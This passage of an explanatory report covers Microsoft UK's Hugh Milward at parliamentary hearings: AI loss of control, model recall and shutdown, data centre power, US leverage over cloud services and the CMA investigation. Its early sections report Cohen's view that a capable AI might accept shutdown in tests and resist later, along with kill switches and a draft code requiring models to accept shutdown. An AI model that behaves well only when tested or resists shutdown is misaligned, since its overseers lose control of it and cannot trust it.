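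The other two companies gave somewhat better answers. Gennai was less worried than Fletcher because people set an AI system's objective, then build, test and monitor the system. Osborne's example of the dog shows the weakness in this argument, because people had set the dog's objective too. Joseph's answer was the most practical. He wanted a clear definition of unacceptable risk and regulators with the skills to recognise it, and he suggested using other AI models, along with people, to check a system's results.

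Sir Nigel Shadbolt, the Oxford computer scientist, was in the room and was less critical of the panel. When Bell asked him whether big technology companies were being a little blasé, he said he found the witnesses well informed and alert to the issues. He also told MPs to consider how AI could learn from aviation, where software goes through extraordinary testing.

### Recalling a model and switching it off

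In November 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked Microsoft and Meta whether a company could recall an unsafe model like any other product. The committee's *Large language models* (2023) shows that Rob Sherman of Meta talked mostly about checks before release and guidance for businesses that use a model. PC Gamer reported that Owen Larter of Microsoft gave no answer. Little can be inferred from his silence, because Stowell was short of time and had invited him to speak only if he had something "really exciting" to add.

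Microsoft can recall a model that runs only on its own servers, but once a developer has published a model for download, nobody can retrieve all the copies. Larter had said earlier in the session that companies should be very careful about releasing the most capable models openly.

Milward does not seem to have discussed loss of control in public since 2023, but Microsoft has begun to address the risk in its own models. In February 2025 it listed advanced autonomy among the dangerous capabilities it would look for in its most powerful models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company works out how each of these capabilities could cause harm, then uses the results to guide its tests.

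Microsoft also set up a team in November 2025 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025). A month later, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the team, said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could "run away from us", Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reported. His pledge is close to the condition Fletcher had proposed, though Microsoft would decide for itself when a system had become too dangerous.

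On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which Suleyman described as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This is a much more direct answer to Fletcher than Milward gave her.

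The code is still a draft, and Microsoft was not yet using it in training. A revised version is due to guide the company's models from 2027. Gibson (2026) explained in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that it covers the models Microsoft builds itself. It would therefore not bind the many models Microsoft sells for OpenAI and other developers. Writing a rule also does not ensure that a model will follow it. If Cohen is right, a sufficiently capable system might accept shutdown in every test and resist later, so people would need a way to stop it that does not depend on its cooperation.

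The co-pilot principle fits Microsoft's products less well than it did. Microsoft now sells AI agents, which take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with limited supervision. The web page for Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises an "agentic" model inside GitHub Copilot. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*, the spread of such systems helped shape Microsoft's recent work on its internal AI rules. Today's agents differ from the systems Cohen described because they plan over hours or days and mostly rely on language models that first learned to predict text. But developers also train them with rewards for completing tasks, so Milward could not safely repeat his assurance that Microsoft was not developing the kind of system Cohen described.

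In October 2026, Brad Smith, who leads Milward's department worldwide, called for more regulation and more "kill switches" for AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI*). This is compatible with Milward's view of shutdown as a last resort, but engineers have to build and test the switches before anyone needs them.

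## What does he say about Britain's data centres, jobs and competition rules?

Milward told MPs in 2026 that Britain lacks the electricity for the largest AI data centres, so it should decide which AI work it needs at home and let the rest happen elsewhere. The MPs did not ask him what AI would do to jobs. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the competition investigation into Microsoft's business software, which began in May 2026, so the arguments against it come from the company rather than from him.

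### The technology prosperity deal

During Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the technology prosperity deal, an agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Microsoft announced its largest British investment the same week. On 10 February 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked Milward how significant the deal had been in unlocking that investment. Milward said it was "helpful in focusing our attention".

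He told MPs that Microsoft had invested about £2.5 billion "around four years ago" and another £23 billion "last September or October". The amounts are about right, but Microsoft announced the £2.5 billion in November 2023, little more than two years before the hearing. The second sum was $30 billion, or about £22 billion, for the years to 2028. Only about half of that was capital spending on things like data centres, and the rest was the cost of running Microsoft's British operations.

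Byrne asked what the "bait" had been. Milward mentioned the deal's focus on quantum computing and its promise of closer cooperation on AI security, neither of which explains a decision to spend billions on data centres. He also said other aspects of Britain's investment climate were "perhaps more effective" at attracting money. The deal had been suspended by then, and he said Microsoft's investment would continue regardless. On his own account, the deal seems unlikely to have caused the investment. Ben Richardson of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, said his firm had decided to build two of its three British data centres before the deal.

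### Electricity and "right-sizing"

Milward appeared before the same committee again on 14 April 2026, for its inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. OpenAI had recently shelved Stargate UK, its British data centre project, citing energy costs and regulation. Sarah Edwards, the Labour MP chairing the session, asked how well placed Britain's AI infrastructure was to support growth.

Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that how much a data centre's location mattered depended on what Britain wanted to do. Developers train a large model once, over weeks or months, and location hardly matters because no customer is waiting for an answer. Inference is the engineers' term for running the finished model, which happens every time somebody uses it. Location matters more then, because distance can slow the reply and some customers want their data to stay in the country.

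He questioned whether training models in Britain had any value, since energy there is expensive and grid connections are slow. He said companies could train them wherever power was cheap and available, then decide separately where to run them or fine-tune them (adapt them with extra data). He did not name any kind of model that Britain must train for itself, saying it depended on what the country meant by "sovereign" and how much risk it would accept for each kind of work.

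He gave two examples of the grid problem, without naming either site. Microsoft was planning a data centre in the north of England that it could not switch on until 2033, even if it finished building within 18 months. It had also put £2.5 billion to £3 billion into a project due to open at the end of 2026, but the planned upgrade to an electricity substation had not happened. For the next 18 months Microsoft would not get its full supply, and it would have to shut down the entire data centre at 20 minutes' notice if told to. Milward called this "a pretty unsustainable situation", though he did not blame National Grid when Dan Aldridge invited him to.

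The other witnesses described similar problems. Clinton Hasell of Kao Data, a British data centre company, said the network operator had given 2037 as the date for more power at the company's Harlow site. Matthew Evans of techUK said most operators waited three to eight years. He also cited a Social Market Foundation estimate that energy for a 100-megawatt data centre costs £220 million a year in Britain, £156 million in France, £67 million in Sweden and £55 million in the United States.

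Evans wanted the government to reform the levies that raise energy bills. Milward thought supply was a bigger constraint than price. If he is right, cutting the levies would make existing data centres cheaper to run but would not get new ones connected any sooner.

Milward said it was not possible to set up a one-gigawatt data centre in Britain. The Stack, a technology news site, printed this as "one gigabyte", which is a measure of data rather than power. One gigawatt would equal more than half the capacity of all Britain's data centres, which Edwards had put at about 1.6 gigawatts. Microsoft was building one site of that size in the United States. Milward said that doing without such a site "could be just fine", but that Britain needed to "right-size our ambitions" to the energy it had.

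This is sensible advice for the next few years, because power stations and major grid connections take a long time to build, but it is less useful as a long-term plan. The government wanted at least six gigawatts of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, and Milward did not say whether he thought that target was wrong. He did call for investment in new generation, including nuclear and green power. Hasell suggested charging less for electricity in places such as Scotland that have surplus renewable energy. That would especially suit training AI models, which can happen far from customers.

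Microsoft would also lose little if Britain gave up on training AI models. It can train them in other countries and sell them to British customers, whereas Kao Data needs companies to put their computers in Britain. Hasell asked whether the country wanted to be "an AI maker or an AI taker". He was speaking for his own business too, but a country that only runs other people's models depends on those people continuing to supply them.

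Milward and Hasell also disagreed about copyright. Hasell said British copyright law discouraged companies from training models there but did not affect inference. Milward said restrictions on text and data mining, where computers copy and analyse large amounts of material, would also hamper fine-tuning and inference. So even if companies did all their training abroad, Microsoft would still want looser copyright rules in Britain.

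### The case for domestic capability

Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, gave evidence just before Milward's panel. They did not want Britain to compete with America and China to build the largest models either. Lawrence told the Business and Trade Committee that talk of a race distracted ministers from problems in health, social care and education. He wanted universities to help councils and small firms build tools for their own work.

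His example was South Cambridgeshire council, where planning officers were developing AI tools with the universities of Cambridge and Liverpool. He put the cost at about £20,000. Four months in, he said, there were big announcements that Google would solve planning across the country, and he got an email asking what this meant for the project.

Hall wanted more use of small language models, which a council or university can run without buying into a large company's platform. She thought the government's £500 million sovereign AI fund could pay for people to build their own. When Aldridge asked whether Britain had outsourced AI development to "private billionaires with zero loyalty" to the country, she answered "Yes." Lawrence was more careful, saying the companies were not evil but their incentives differed from the public's interests.

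One cheap council project is weak evidence for a national policy, and many small tools would still run on Microsoft's or Amazon's computers. Lawrence and Hall's argument is strongest for routine local tasks, where a modest model is good enough and the staff know the problem better than a distant supplier does.

Milward had made a similar argument about adoption in February. He said the benefits of a new technology often go to the economies that adopt it fastest, not to its inventors. He also said Britain might do better to build and export AI services than to copy expensive infrastructure and models. Microsoft's index of AI use ranked Britain eighth among about 100 countries in the first half of 2025, and then ninth.

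The disagreement is about who controls the software between the model and the user. Lawrence expected much of the next decade's progress to come from orchestration, meaning software that coordinates AI models and tools to do a job. He was hopeful because an 11-year-old could do it. Milward used "orchestration" to describe Microsoft's marketplace of about 10,000 AI services. Britain could adopt AI very quickly through that marketplace while becoming more dependent on Microsoft.

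In April he said about 1,500 of those services ran on models physically located in Britain, although he had said 1,800 in February. He did not explain the difference, and both figures were probably rough. By either figure, more than four-fifths of the services ran elsewhere.

### Could Washington switch it off?

MPs were more worried about American control than about where the computers were. In February, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that Trump had threatened allies with tariffs over Greenland, and asked whether Britain should worry that Microsoft was so deeply embedded in its government. Milward replied that Microsoft's British infrastructure was "not on wheels". Maynard said he was less worried about the investment than about Britain's safety. A data centre can stay in Britain while its owner obeys an order from Washington to stop serving a customer.

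When Byrne pressed the point, Milward said customers had several protections. They could add their own encryption, and a product called Azure Local could run some kinds of work for a time while disconnected from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft would also defend government customers in American courts, and Britain could join a governance structure the company was building for the EU. He added that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that bought one of its greatest exports.

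Encryption stops outsiders from reading data but does not keep a service running. Azure Local comes closer to solving Byrne's problem, though only for some work and for a limited period. A promise to fight in court has some value, but Microsoft would have to obey if it lost. Anton Carniaux, who led public and legal affairs for Microsoft in France, was more candid than Milward. In June 2025 he told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement, though he said it had never happened.

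Maynard then raised the case of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court prosecutor who had lost access to his email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Milward said the decision was the court's, "not Microsoft's". Martin Wrigley, another Liberal Democrat, suggested that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction. "We did," Milward said, before comparing the court's control of its accounts with Parliament's control of MPs' email. The inaccuracy that Microsoft later corrected was serious because this was the only real case MPs had for testing his assurances.

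In April Justin Madders, a Labour MP, asked about the security of local data centres. "Actually, more secure is more secure," Milward said, meaning that keeping data inside national borders does not protect it by itself. He is right about hackers, and a large company can afford better defences than most councils. But his answer does not address the risk from a foreign government with legal power over the supplier.

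### Jobs and the 23 million hours

Although the April inquiry was about the workforce, the MPs on Milward's panel asked mainly about energy, chips and copyright. He came closest to discussing the workforce in February, when John Cooper, a Conservative, asked whether AI was a financial bubble. Milward said AI raised productivity when companies built it into the way they worked and that there was "plenty of proof", but he gave no example. Higher productivity can let an employer produce more or employ fewer people, and he did not say which he expected. In 2023 he had said that AI would add to what people do without replacing them.

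On LinkedIn he promoted a more specific claim, that AI could save the British public sector 23 million hours a week. It comes from a report by Microsoft, which sells AI tools to the public sector. Britain has about six million public employees, so the saving would be nearly four hours each, or roughly a tenth of a full-time week. The figure looks like an average saving multiplied by the whole workforce, which includes nurses, soldiers and teaching assistants who spend much of their day away from a computer.

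In late 2024 the government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and Teams, for a three-month trial. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or a little over two hours a week. If all six million public employees saved that much, the total would be about 13 million hours a week. Even this figure is generous, because civil servants do more office work than most public employees and were judging their own savings. But AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the potential may now be larger.

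Saving workers time also doesn't necessarily improve services, especially if the time comes in five-minute gaps between meetings. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial from the same period and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. The 23 million figure doesn't account for the price of the software or how workers would use the time.

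### The business climate

When Milward warned MPs in February 2023 about Britain's reputation for tough regulation, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was reviewing Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. The CMA blocked the purchase that April, then approved a revised version in October after Microsoft agreed that another company, Ubisoft, would hold the rights to stream Activision's games outside Europe. Milward's warning may have reflected other investors' views, but Microsoft had an obvious reason to make it.

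He was much happier in February 2026, at least about AI. He said Microsoft's view of British AI regulation was "pretty positive" and placed the British approach between the American one and a more bureaucratic European one. He still wanted the law to concentrate on uses, but he also thought it sensible to ensure that customers understand a model's capabilities and dependencies. That goes further than anything he told MPs about models in 2023, though it is a much lighter duty than the licences Microsoft proposed later that year. He also said Microsoft had written a draft AI bill.

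### The CMA's investigation

Businesses can run Microsoft's database program on computers rented from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. In July 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its software than it charged customers of its own cloud, Azure. This makes Azure look cheaper even if the rivals' computers cost no more. The CMA also found that Amazon and Microsoft each received up to 40% of British spending on cloud services.

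CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, sets out the regulator's decision to investigate whether to give Microsoft strategic market status (SMS) in business software. The CMA made this decision because it saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, although Amazon and Microsoft had agreed to reduce the fees they charge customers for moving data to another cloud. SMS is for companies with substantial and entrenched market power, and it allows the CMA to impose rules on their conduct. It does not mean that a company has broken the law.

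In March, the CMA announced that it had decided to investigate. It said it had heard concerns about Windows, Office and related products, and wanted rival AI tools to have a fair chance as Microsoft built its own AI tools into those products. A written question published by UK Parliament in May nevertheless described the announcement as a "finding" that this use of AI risked distorting competition. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the scope of investigations was a matter for the CMA.

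The investigation opened on 14 May. Microsoft (2026) replied on 4 June in a submission that does not name Milward. It argued that the CMA was treating five separate products as one: office software, PC operating systems, server operating systems, databases and security software. It said that each had strong competitors, such as Google's in office software, that Copilot was an optional extra, and that AI was making it easier for small companies to compete. Microsoft also said its licence fees were a tiny share of Amazon's and Google's cloud revenue, and that both rivals were growing fast.

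Some of Microsoft's evidence is persuasive. More than two-thirds of the computing that customers do on Azure runs on Linux, a free rival to Microsoft's server software, so many customers have an alternative. Other evidence is weaker. Microsoft cited ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, but a company whose employees use ChatGPT may still have to buy Word and Excel. It also pointed out that many customers of Okta, which sells login software, combine products from different suppliers. Okta's customers have already chosen a competitor to one Microsoft product, so they are a poor guide to what other customers can do. Amazon's worldwide growth does not show that a British hospital with years of records in a Microsoft database can move them cheaply.

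Milward had made a related case for openness in February, when Wrigley asked how much room Microsoft left for British firms. He said Azure was "a long way from being just Microsoft", whereas Microsoft 365, the company's office software, was "our own". The CMA is now investigating this second kind of product, partly because its licensing affects competition between Azure and other clouds, a concern that an open marketplace on Azure does not address.

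Lawrence had raised the CMA in April, two weeks after its announcement. He urged MPs to support the regulator's powers to make room for smaller firms, and said this was "not pro-big tech; it is pro-innovation". None of the MPs asked Milward about the investigation when he took his seat afterwards.

On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in all five areas. It said the company's strength came from the barriers customers face when switching (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). A Microsoft spokesperson disagreed, saying all its products worked with competing services. Before taking any action, the CMA planned to look further at whether customers could freely choose the best AI tools and whether other suppliers could compete fairly with Copilot (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*).

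The CMA published responses to its proposal on 2 December. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), Microsoft argued that the proposed scope was too broad and that commercial success was not evidence of entrenched power. Google, a competitor, supported designation. So did the Open Cloud Coalition, which includes Google and cited a Social Market Foundation estimate that Microsoft's licensing costs the public sector about £60 million a year.

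The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation would not by itself change Microsoft's prices or products. The CMA would need a separate legal process to impose any rules, so customers would probably wait well beyond February for any change in what they pay.
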